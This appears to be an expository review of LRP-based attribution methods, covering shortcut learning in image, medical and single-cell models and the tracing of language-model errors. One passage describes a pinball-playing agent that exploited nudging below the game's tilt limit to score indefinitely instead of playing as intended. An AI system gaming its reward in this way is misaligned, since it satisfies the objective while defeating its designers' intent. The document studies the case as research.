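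The LRP heatmaps for the neural network were bright over the horse and rider. On some pictures, the heatmaps for the Fisher-vector classifier were brightest over a line of text in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. The researchers then searched the collection and found this kind of text in about a fifth of the horse pictures, which came from the same horse-themed website.

Editing images confirmed the suspicion that the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the tag. With the tag removed from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. With the tag added to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. The edited examples are few, but across the test set the Fisher-vector classifier also detected a considerably larger share of tagged horses than of untagged ones, while the tag made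 little difference to the network.

The edited pictures are strong evidence that the classifier used the tag, but four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of those showed riding competitions, and the classifier's heatmaps marked the hurdles. The evidence that it used the hurdles is weaker, because it consists only of the heatmaps and a higher detection rate on pictures with hurdles, with no test on edited pictures. The network also did better on pictures with hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this to the horses' pose in mid-jump, since the network's heatmaps marked the horses and not the hurdles. But they made those heatmaps using the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and Sixt and colleagues later found that heatmaps made with this setting depend very little on a network's final layers. The edited pictures show independently of the heatmaps that the network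 ignored the tag, but no comparable test shows that it ignored the hurdles.

The paper also suggests two reasons why only the Fisher-vector classifier learned the tag. This classifier summarises eight areas of the picture separately, so it easily picks up a mark that always appears in the same area. The network had already been trained on zebras and sorrel horses in ImageNet, so it was less likely to rely on a substitute for the horse. The Fisher-vector classifier also recognised boats largely by the water in the lower part of the picture. A boat that hid the water counted as evidence against the boat class, and the classifier labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

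### An agent that ignored the flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that had learned to play the Atari game Video Pinball from the screen and the score, and that outscored people. After long training, its heatmaps were bright over a few high-scoring switches and dark over the flippers, which players normally use to keep the ball in play. When the researchers watched the games, they saw that the agent moved the ball by nudging the table. It ran the ball over one switch four times to activate a multiplier, then passed it back and forth over a switch to score indefinitely. A real pinball machine ends the turn after a few strong shoves, but the agent had learned to keep its nudges below the game's limit.

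What the agent did was confirmed by watching the games, not by an intervention such as blanking out the flippers on the screen to see whether the agent's choices changed.

It's debatable whether this was a fault. The training rewarded points, and Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that the agent met its training objective. It would become a fault if someone updated the game to penalise nudging, or wanted a system that could play pinball as people do. The researchers argue that heatmaps made the strategy clear from a single game, while an observer without them would have had to watch many more. This seems plausible for someone who sees only the screen, but the agent chooses its moves from a short list of buttons, and a count of its button presses would presumably have shown that it didn't need the flippers. The paper also reports a more obvious fault, visible in the play itself, in agents that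 played Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Fully trained agents failed to press the button that launches a new ball, because they had rarely needed it in the later stages of training.

### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

The researchers found these cases by inspecting individual heatmaps, which is too slow for a large collection. They therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a class into groups so that a person has to look at only a few from each. It works as follows:

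1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a coarse grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells, and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. Build a graph that links each heatmap to the $k$ most similar ones, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps. In the matrix $W$, the entry $w_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they don't.
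4. Compute the matrix $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links, and find the eigenvalues of $L$.
5. List the eigenvalues from the smallest upwards and look for a sudden jump, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests how many groups there are, and a standard clustering algorithm applied to the eigenvectors assigns each heatmap to a group.
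6. Look at the pictures and heatmaps in each group, and decide whether the feature they share belongs to the task.

An example with six heatmaps shows why the eigenvalues reveal groups. Suppose three are bright over a tag and three over a horse, and each is linked only to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues of $L$ are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The number of zeros always equals the number of completely separate groups. If one tag heatmap is also linked to one horse heatmap, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. There is now strictly only one group, but the small second eigenvalue and the jump after it show that the group almost splits into two. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which makes the eigenvalues comparable between classes of different sizes.

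SpRAy sorted the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other surroundings, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide ones. The network's heatmaps formed a single group. The researchers already knew about the tag, so this tested whether SpRAy could recover a known shortcut. The heatmaps also seemed necessary, because when the researchers clustered the photographs themselves, the groups reflected colour and composition, and the tag didn't stand out. As the split between upright and wide pictures shows, SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies, so a cue that appears in a different place in every picture might not form a group.

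The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, but SpRAy revealed a fault they had missed in how the network classified aeroplanes. The eigenvalues for this class had unusually large gaps, and one small group of heatmaps was bright along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepts only square inputs, so the software that prepared the photographs had filled the empty strips by repeating the border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced smooth bands of blue.

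To test whether the network used these bands, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled them in other ways or cropped the picture to a square. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise the most and plain sky blue the least. Noise might disturb the network for other reasons, so that result alone would prove little. On pictures without aeroplanes, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, and the choice of filling mattered more at the top and bottom than at the sides. Together these results are good evidence that the network had learned to treat smooth bands of sky as a sign of an aeroplane.

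It is less clear how much harm this did. The researchers report average changes in the score, but not how many pictures changed class. They note that the network doesn't mainly depend on the borders to recognise aeroplanes. They warn that the network might raise many false alarms if used with a camera pointed at the sky, but they didn't test this. They advise changing the data and preprocessing in later versions of the model.

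### A thousand classes

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet, whose usual version has 1,000 classes. No one can reasonably compare the eigenvalues of so many classes by eye, so they gave each class a separability score:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

Here $\mathbb{K}$ is a set of ways to cluster the class's heatmaps, and $R(C)$ measures how far apart the clusters in $C$ are compared with the spread within them. A high score means the model seems to use distinct strategies for different pictures of the same class. An auditor can start with the highest-scoring classes.

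Applied to VGG-16, the method flagged a variety of suspicious image features. The "laptop" class had a large cluster of almost identical computer-generated images of a laptop lid. The method also found a watermark in the corner of garbage truck pictures, a grey border around mountain bikes, and large Chinese characters across pictures of cartons. For "stole", a kind of shawl, the heads of the mannequins wearing it had high relevance.

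To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged whether each contained a likely spurious cue. The score agreed well with their judgement among the top 20. In the other two groups it did little better than chance, and some of the lowest-scoring classes contained suspicious cues. They conclude that a high score is an excellent indicator of a shortcut and that a low score does not guarantee the absence of one. The test supports the conclusion about low scores, but the claim about high scores is too strong, because the researchers relied on their own understanding of the classes and pictures rather than testing whether removing a cue changed the model's answers.

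The cluster that contributes most to a high score isn't necessarily the suspicious one. For "swimming trunks", the top cluster consisted of ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The suspicious cluster, in which every picture showed a man's bare upper body, came third out of 32. It separated best when Anders and colleagues clustered relevance in an intermediate layer instead of over the pixels, probably because a torso can appear anywhere in a picture. They acknowledge that a person still has to make the final decision.

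They tested several cues by adding them to every picture in a validation set of 100 classes. The network was a VGG-16 that they had trained for ten more epochs on unaltered pictures. Adding a jigsaw cutting pattern made its accuracy collapse, and the Chinese characters from the carton pictures also had a clear effect. The mannequin's head had a slight effect, while the garbage truck watermark, a small web watermark from the carton pictures and the rounded corners of some "stole" pictures had little.

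This result matters for judging heatmaps as a way of finding errors, because all six cues had looked suspicious but half of them barely changed the network's accuracy. The cutting pattern had the largest effect, but it is also the hardest cue to call spurious, since it is arguably what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle. Anders and colleagues note that in many of these pictures it was the only feature that defined the class.

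The garbage truck result surprised the researchers because LRP had marked that watermark strongly. The heatmap could still be right. Adding the watermark to a picture of a goldfish tests whether it can outweigh the evidence for a goldfish, but the network may use it only as additional evidence when a truck is already visible. Removing the watermark from truck pictures would test that better. Another possibility, which Clark and colleagues raised, is that the watermark is simply conspicuous.

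### Text in pictures

An audit of models that learn without class labels also found a shortcut based on the garbage truck watermark. One such model, CLIP, learns from captioned pictures from the internet to give each picture a list of numbers (its representation) similar to the list it gives the caption. Developers then train small classifiers on these representations for their own tasks. A shortcut in CLIP could therefore affect many systems whose developers never checked for it.

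Such a model has no class score to explain, so Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, explained the similarity between pairs of pictures instead. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$th number in the representation of picture $x$, the similarity of $x$ and $x'$ is the sum of the products $\Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$. Their method, BiLRP, applies LRP to each of these numbers and multiplies the results:

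$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every score in one picture by every score in the other, so each final score belongs to a pair of features. In the small horse-and-tag network, we can treat the two hidden neurons as the representation. A photograph with a horse and a tag has activations of 4 and 1, and a photograph with only a tag has 3 and 0, so their similarity is $4 \times 3 + 1 \times 0 = 12$, all of it from $h_1$. Under the basic rule, the tag accounts for 3 of the 4 units of $h_1$'s activation in the first photograph and all 3 in the second. BiLRP therefore assigns 9 of the 12 to the pair of tags and the remaining 3 to the horse in the first photograph paired with the tag in the second.

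BiLRP indicated that CLIP rated two garbage truck pictures as similar largely because of the logo in the corner. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which are trained by matching altered versions of the same picture, relied on the truck. In fish pictures, all three models responded mainly to the people and barely to the fish.

Kauffmann and colleagues then trained classifiers on the representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They tested the truck classifiers again after adding the logo to every picture. For fish, they kept only the pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, with an ordinary network trained on class labels for comparison.

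| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is among the best evidence that heatmaps can identify a real fault. BiLRP had singled out CLIP, and CLIP was the only model the logo clearly harmed. The small drop for the ordinary network also fits the weak effect Anders and colleagues found with VGG-16. The fish result is harder to interpret, because pictures with people may simply be more difficult. The ordinary network lost 2 points on them. Barlow Twins lost 7.5, which suggests its focus on people mattered, but CLIP lost only 2.7 even though BiLRP had shown it focusing on faces.

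### Chest X-rays

The same audit covered PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions. Kauffmann and colleagues simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when there were few scans of infected patients. They combined 2,597 older X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from a public GitHub collection, 342 of which showed COVID-19. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representations reached 88.6 percent accuracy, averaged over the two classes.

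This figure combines very different results for the NIH and GitHub scans. The classifier got every NIH test scan right but only 75.2 percent of the GitHub ones, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 percent of the negative GitHub scans. This was about 10 of 25 scans, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it is far too high for a diagnostic tool. Every COVID-19 scan had come from GitHub, so any sign of a scan's origin would have helped the classifier during training.

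For two pairs of COVID-19 scans, BiLRP attributed the similarity PubMedCLIP found to text-like annotations that both scans in a pair contained. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that reliance on text explains the false alarms. This is plausible, but the error rates show only that the classifier performed poorly on GitHub's negative scans, and other differences between the sources could have contributed. The truck experiment is more direct evidence of CLIP's reliance on text than the X-ray results are of PubMedCLIP's.

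BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* attributes PubMedCLIP's reliance on annotations to CLIP. That is likely, since PubMedCLIP was trained starting from CLIP. However, its further training also involved matching pictures with text, which could itself reward reading annotations. Either way, developers who build on CLIP should check for the problem.

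### A detector that failed on better pictures

Some faults don't show up clearly in heatmaps. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple system for finding manufacturing defects, which measures the pixel-by-pixel distance between a picture and pictures of good products. On five products, it reached an F1 score of 0.92. (The F1 score combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct.) Its heatmaps mostly marked the actual defects, which would probably have satisfied an operator, but some relevance was scattered over the background.

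The researchers converted the picture into a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns and back again, which leaves the output unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to the patterns. Most of the stray relevance came from very fine detail. They then replaced the software that shrank the pictures with a better version that smooths out such detail. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects the system missed rose from 4 to 26 percent, because the system had been using noise as part of the evidence for a defect and the new pictures contained less of it. The F1 score of PatchCore, a neural network built for the same purpose, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85.

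This audit is particularly useful because it tested a change that a factory might make. It also shows that ordinary heatmaps can look reassuring when the system has a serious weakness, and that an auditor may need to examine features other than pixels.

### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's scans

Software that prepares brain scans often removes the skull and other tissue outside the brain. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, suspected that this skull-stripping gave networks an unintended cue for Alzheimer's disease. They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. To find out what a network needed, they trained it on whole heads, on stripped brains, and on versions of both reduced to pure black and white at three brightness thresholds. These versions show shapes but no contrast between grey and white matter. Each accuracy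 below is a percentage averaged over up to 30 training runs, which typically varied by four or five points.

| Picture | Whole head | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scan | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| Black and white, lowest threshold | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7 | 79.6 |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0 | 81.6 |

With the skull removed, a network performed as well, or nearly as well, without any tissue contrast as with it. At the lowest threshold, little more than the outline of the brain remained, but accuracy was still 78.1 percent. The LRP heatmaps were consistent with this, with relevance concentrated at the tissue boundary. Tinauer and colleagues made these heatmaps with the positive-only rule. Sixt and colleagues thought this rule's insensitivity to the final layers might be harmless for such scans.

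The finding that Tinauer and colleagues call a Clever Hans effect is only partly comparable to the horse tag. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use that shrinkage as a sign of the disease, so a network that relies on the brain's shape may be relying on something real. A mark that the skull-stripping software leaves differently on patients' scans and healthy ones would be spurious. The experiment doesn't separate the two, because removing the skull both exposes the brain's true outline and creates an artificial edge around it. Scans stripped by different software or taken from another collection would help to separate them.

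The retrained networks also show what information is sufficient, not what the original network used. The heatmaps are meant to connect the two, but the link is weak. Heatmaps from black-and-white brains had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with those from normal stripped brains, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for whole heads, but the areas with the highest relevance overlapped by only about a sixth. Tinauer and colleagues recommend controlling preprocessing more carefully and using scans that measure tissue properties directly.

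### Gene order in single-cell models

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) audited models that learn from gene activity in individual cells. One family, Cell2Sentence, turns each cell into a list of gene names, most active first, and processes the list with a language model. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' representations to recognise cell types, then used LRP to score each gene.

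The results were mostly reassuring. Genes that biologists already use to identify a cell type ranked higher by relevance than by activity alone. Among 22 subtypes of blood cell, relevance matched these known genes less well when the classifier was wrong, so a poor match might help to flag doubtful answers. But relevance was heavily concentrated on the first genes in the list, especially in the largest language model. A model could have learned to favour early positions whatever genes appeared there. The researchers say the heatmaps can't establish this, since the most active genes, which come first, may also be the most informative. Moving the same genes to other positions would be a more direct test, although a reordered list would be unlike anything in the training data.

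In a second experiment, the conclusion depended on the choice of comparison. The researchers trained a model to predict the effects of altering one gene, using simulated cells in which they knew which genes regulated which. They checked whether relevance identified the genes that the altered gene directly controls, realistically assuming that a biologist knew the answer only for the six most strongly affected genes. The scores did much better than chance when compared with randomly chosen targets, but no better than chance when compared with rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of connections. The scores had picked out genes that respond strongly rather than those under direct control, so someone who ran only the first comparison would have reported a false discovery.

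Attribution was more successful at indicating when this model's predictions were good. The share of relevance assigned to the input identifying the altered gene had a rank correlation of 0.90 with prediction quality, and still 0.67 after the researchers accounted for simple properties of the predictions. This could help someone decide which predictions to trust, although the evidence comes from one model and simulated data.

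### What the audits leave uncounted

None of these audits can measure what share of a model's faults it found, because nobody has a complete list of them. The share may be well below 100 percent. Inspection by eye missed the aeroplane borders, even though the collection had only 20 classes. SpRAy can miss faults too. When Anders and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with planted colours, one network often mistook coloured digits for the class associated with the colour, yet the network's separability score was close to zero.

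False alarms are equally hard to count, because researchers describe the heatmaps that revealed a fault but usually not how many suspicious ones they dismissed. The six cues that Anders and colleagues added to ImageNet pictures come closest to giving a success rate, but the sample is small, and the researchers had picked those cues as promising.

Simpler checks would have found some of the faults. Sorting the chest X-ray errors by source was enough to reveal the problem, though not its cause. Sorting requires a record of where each scan came from, whereas BiLRP can be used without one. Other researchers covered the lungs in chest X-rays, an experiment that also needed no heatmaps. The gene model had a larger overall error than a method that always predicts the average response, which can be discovered without attribution.

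The horse tag is a better case for heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two classifiers' average precision class by class. This singled out birds, dogs and sheep, but not horses, boats or aeroplanes, because the older model's shortcuts kept its results for those classes close to the network's. The heatmaps led them to compare tagged and untagged pictures, which exposed the shortcut immediately. They think the tag would probably have remained unnoticed without methods like LRP, since it had escaped attention for almost a decade. That may be right, but software that detects printed text could also have counted the tags in each class, and they didn't compare SpRAy with that kind of search.

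## Tracing known errors in language models

When a language model gives a wrong answer, the operator wants to know which part of the prompt led to the mistake, and whether a different prompt or more training would prevent it. In one respect this is easier than auditing a model for unknown shortcuts, because the operator already knows which output to explain. But prompts can run to thousands of words, answers consist of many successive choices, and transformers perform operations that the original LRP rules don't cover.

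### Rules for attention

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a logit for every token that could come next. Inside the network, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention layers move information between tokens. They compute a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $V$ from each hidden state, score how well the query at position $j$ matches the key at each position $i$, convert the scores into weights that add up to one, and use the weights to average the values:

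$$Z_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{Z_{ji}}}{\sum_m e^{Z_{jm}}}, \qquad O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key and $p$ indexes the entries of a value. The middle step is the softmax function. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proposed rules for the operations in this calculation and the surrounding layers that cause problems for LRP.

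One such operation is the multiplication of two activations. In an ordinary layer one factor is a fixed weight, so the activation can take all the relevance, but in $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ both factors depend on the prompt. An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. Its heatmaps show which tokens supplied information, but not what made the network attend to them. AttnLRP gives each factor half. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so Shapley values with a baseline of zero also divide it equally. Together with the epsilon rule for the sum over positions, this gives

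$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{jp})$$

The rule for the values is the same, except that it sums over $j$. AttnLRP divides relevance between queries and keys in the same way.

The softmax function creates a different problem, because its outputs aren't zero when its inputs are. Four scores of zero produce four weights of 0.25, and none of the scores deserves credit for them. Earlier attempts to use the standard rules here were numerically unstable. AttnLRP approximates the function by its slope at the actual scores and lets the constant part of the approximation absorb the remaining relevance:

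$$R(Z_{ji}) = Z_{ji}\Big(R(A_{ji}) - A_{ji}\sum_m R(A_{jm})\Big)$$

This amounts to gradient times input for that one step, and it doesn't conserve relevance.

Normalisation layers divide a hidden state by a measure of its size, such as its standard deviation, so doubling every number in the hidden state leaves the result almost unchanged. A slope-based approximation would therefore assign almost no relevance to the inputs and nearly all of it to the approximation's constant term. CP-LRP treats the divisor as a constant, so relevance passes through the layer unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues keep this rule and derive it from a Taylor expansion around zero.

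A small example shows how the product and softmax rules affect a heatmap. Suppose the current position attends to two earlier tokens with scores of 1.10 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The first token's value is 4 and the second's is 0, so the output is 3. Suppose the output's relevance is also 3.

| Method | First token | Second token | Current position | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
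| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.71 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.09 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | −1 | | |

AttnLRP assigns 1.5 to the first token's value and 1.5 to its attention weight. The softmax rule passes only 0.41 of the attention weight's 1.5 down to the score, and the first token's key and the current position's query share that 0.41. The last row shows the result of removing one token and giving the other all the attention. The output falls to 0 when we remove the first token, but rises to 4 when we remove the second, which had been drawing attention away from the first. Neither LRP method shows this effect of the second token here.

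To test faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues measured the same kind of gap as Lee and Millan Arias, but replaced tokens with a neutral value instead of blurring parts of images. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP, 4.05 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for gradient times input. The methods ranked in the same order on film reviews. On an image transformer, however, replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule improved CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP with the gamma rule reached 6.19. The choice of rule for the linear layers mattered far more there than the treatment of attention.

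No version of LRP is best for every language model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Arras and colleagues attributed the difference between the two forms' logits to the input tokens and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. On a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, the subject was among them in 88 percent of sentences with AttnLRP and 69 percent with the version of LRP that treats attention weights as constant. On the small version of GPT-2, AttnLRP did slightly worse than the constant-wethe version, at 71 percent against 74, and another method, ALTI-Logit, reached 87 percent. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why the order reversed,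 since the two models have mostly similar components. Their test also assumes that a model that chose the right verb form did so because of the subject.

Arras and colleagues also showed that AttnLRP can run as gradient times input on a slightly altered network. For example, the program writes each product as two equal halves and treats one half as a constant when it calculates the gradient. The output stays the same but the gradient halves, which has the same effect as the equal split. This ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing software, but it doesn't settle whether the rules cover everything they should. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the part of the input that gives each token's position.

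### Relevance and the effect of removing a word

People reading a heatmap usually want to know what the model would have done without the highlighted words. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how well relevance predicts this. They trained BERT, a 12-layer language model, to judge whether film reviews were favourable. They masked each token in turn and compared the change in the logit with the token's relevance. The average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP on single sentences, and 0.25 and 0.26 on full reviews.

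You and colleagues blame two of AttnLRP's rules. The equal split makes relevance depend on the order in which a program multiplies. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If the program multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, the inputs receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. In either order, setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24.

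The researchers confirmed this on a small network for handwritten digits that used attention without softmax, where the order of multiplication doesn't affect the output. The scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.79, but neither set correlated much with leave-one-out scores (0.07 and −0.07). Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so their order can't be changed. The result shows a flaw in the rule, but not how much that flaw distorts the heatmaps of real language models.

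The researchers also suspect the softmax rule. If several scores are large and nearly equal, the slope at that point may be a poor guide to what would happen if a token were removed. When they replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in some layers of BERT at a time, agreement with leave-one-out improved most in the middle and later layers. This is suggestive, but CP-LRP omits both the softmax step and the equal split, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

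Leave-one-out isn't an obviously correct standard, because removing one of two redundant words may change little. You and colleagues also tested removing tokens cumulatively, and AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens better than leave-one-out did, with a gap of 0.83 against 0.78 on single sentences and 6.36 against 3.14 on full reviews. Still, a low correlation with leave-one-out means that an operator shouldn't use a token's relevance to predict the effect of deleting it.

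At least one newer method uses AttnLRP's disputed rule for approximating the softmax. The method in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the vector that represents the word to be explained and carries it backwards through the network. On a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, it beat gradient-based, attention-based and other decomposition methods on three datasets, but AttnLRP wasn't in that comparison. On reading comprehension, its combined score of 74.8 was only slightly better than the 72.4 from averaging the attention weights.

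### Wrong tokens and their alternatives

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied AttnLRP to the kind of failure that developers actually see. They collected 926 wrong answers on four standard benchmarks from small models in the open Qwen3 series. For each one they looked for the first token that took the answer off course and for an alternative that would have kept it on course. They then explained the difference between the two logits:

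$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{right token})$$

Tokens with positive relevance favoured the mistake, and those with negative relevance favoured the alternative. The subtraction removes evidence that supports both equally, like the old stone walls in the castle photograph.

One prompt asks for a Japan travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. The Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. Tan and colleagues took "and" as the alternative to the comma. The word "commas" in the prompt is the main reason not to write one, so it should have had clearly negative relevance. It did in the 4-billion-parameter version on the same text, but not in the smaller model. They classify the failure as underweighting a relevant token.

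Elsewhere, the paper describes the same case differently. In a comparison of methods, AttnLRP and CP-LRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas", while the gradient mostly marked words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both descriptions can be true if the instruction had positive relevance, which would mean that mentioning commas made the small model more likely to write one. That fault differs from overlooking the instruction and suggests a different remedy. An operator could check for this by rewording the prohibition without the word "commas" and comparing the logits again.

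In a programming task, the 0.6-billion-parameter model made an error because it gave too much weight to one token. The task was to write a function that returns the even digits between two numbers $a$ and $b$. One example in the prompt gave the larger number first, so a correct loop has to start from the smaller of the two. The model started the loop from $a$, and the heatmap showed high relevance for the $a$ in the function's first line. The same token contributed much less in the 8-billion-parameter model.

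Tan and colleagues judged the heatmap alone sufficient to show what went wrong in most of the failures in instruction following, programming and agent tasks. Underweighting of relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. However, a substantial share of the mathematics failures stayed unexplained. In one, the model had correctly begun to write $1.0175^{20}$ as 1.4 but chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Every token needed for the calculation was in the prompt, and the error lay in the arithmetic, which a heatmap over the input does little to explain.

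When the heatmap wasn't enough, Tan and colleagues drew an attribution graph, which shows how much relevance passes between hidden states in successive layers. In one case, the model had finished repeating a request and should have continued with a double angle bracket, but it wrote "First". The heatmap showed strong evidence for both. According to the graph, the evidence for the bracket overtook the evidence for "First" at layer 16, but further contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 put "First" back ahead. The graph shows where the evidence shifted but doesn't explain why the later layers added to "First". Tan and colleagues recommend intervening in the last six to eight layers, where such shifts concentrate. The graphs alone don't show that changing those layers would correct the answers.

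Reading these heatmaps also takes a good deal of judgement. Two annotators independently decided whether each failure had a visible explanation, and at first they agreed on 71 percent of the instruction-following cases, 50 percent of the mathematical ones and 47 percent of the programming ones. They agreed on which pattern an instruction-following failure showed only 39 percent of the time. After they discussed their definitions, which an operator working alone couldn't do, agreement on programming cases rose to 88 percent on whether an explanation was visible and 83 percent on which pattern the failure showed.

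The best evidence that the scores matter comes from a test on 60 failures, in which the researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first. This took 1.7 masked tokens on average with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient, which failed on a few cases. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers could use the scores to decide which part of a prompt to rewrite. But a model that drops one wrong token may produce another wrong one. Masking also can't fix the most common pattern, because deleting words can't make a model give more weight to an instruction.

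### Which failures the method can explain

The first step, finding a usable pair of tokens, excluded most failures.

| Benchmark | Task | Average prompt length (tokens) | Failures | Usable pair found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

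Tan and colleagues asked four large language models to propose the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. An alternative token was harder to find, because substituting it for the wrong one had to put the answer back on a correct course, and for about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2 no token did. The researchers also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which means the model preferred the wrong token by odds of at least 2.7 to 1.

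These conditions select failures that changing one token would have fixed. They exclude failures in which a model lacks the necessary knowledge, starts from a bad plan or makes several small errors that add up. Developers probably care about these failures at least as much as they care about stray commas. The researchers acknowledge that accumulated errors would require explanations of whole phrases or steps. They say they could relax the conditions, since on 12 failures about 7.5 of the 10 most influential tokens stayed the same with other plausible alternatives. But this result doesn't help with failures that no single alternative token would fix.

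The percentages in the table imply roughly 200 usable cases, but the paper's detailed analysis counts only 57 from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH and describes these as all the clean ones. This discrepancy makes it hard to tell how many cases support each reported pattern. The heatmap alone was enough for 34 of the 57.

In the same study, Tan and colleagues used attribution to test whether larger models had really corrected the small one's faults. They ran the versions with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the smallest model's IFEval failures, and the larger models mostly scored the right token above the wrong one. The relevance of the instruction changed from slightly favouring the mistake to clearly opposing it. Where a larger model still made the mistake, the relevance hardly differed between sizes. Tan and colleagues conclude that the improvement from scaling is genuine and doesn't come merely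 from exploiting spurious cues.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Relevance scores add up, at least roughly, to the wrong token's logit minus the right token's. That difference is negative once a model prefers the right token, so some of the scores must have fallen. Only their distribution over the prompt is new information. The change in the instruction's relevance fits the researchers' account, but the relevance of the rest of the prompt and of the answer so far also fell.

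They found a similar trend over the training of Olmo 3 Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They traced the token pairs from its failures at step 1,000 of fine-tuning through about 11 later checkpoints. The preference for the wrong tokens declined steadily, and relevance changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Here too, choosing cases because one checkpoint got them wrong makes the other checkpoints look better, since some of those errors will have been near misses.

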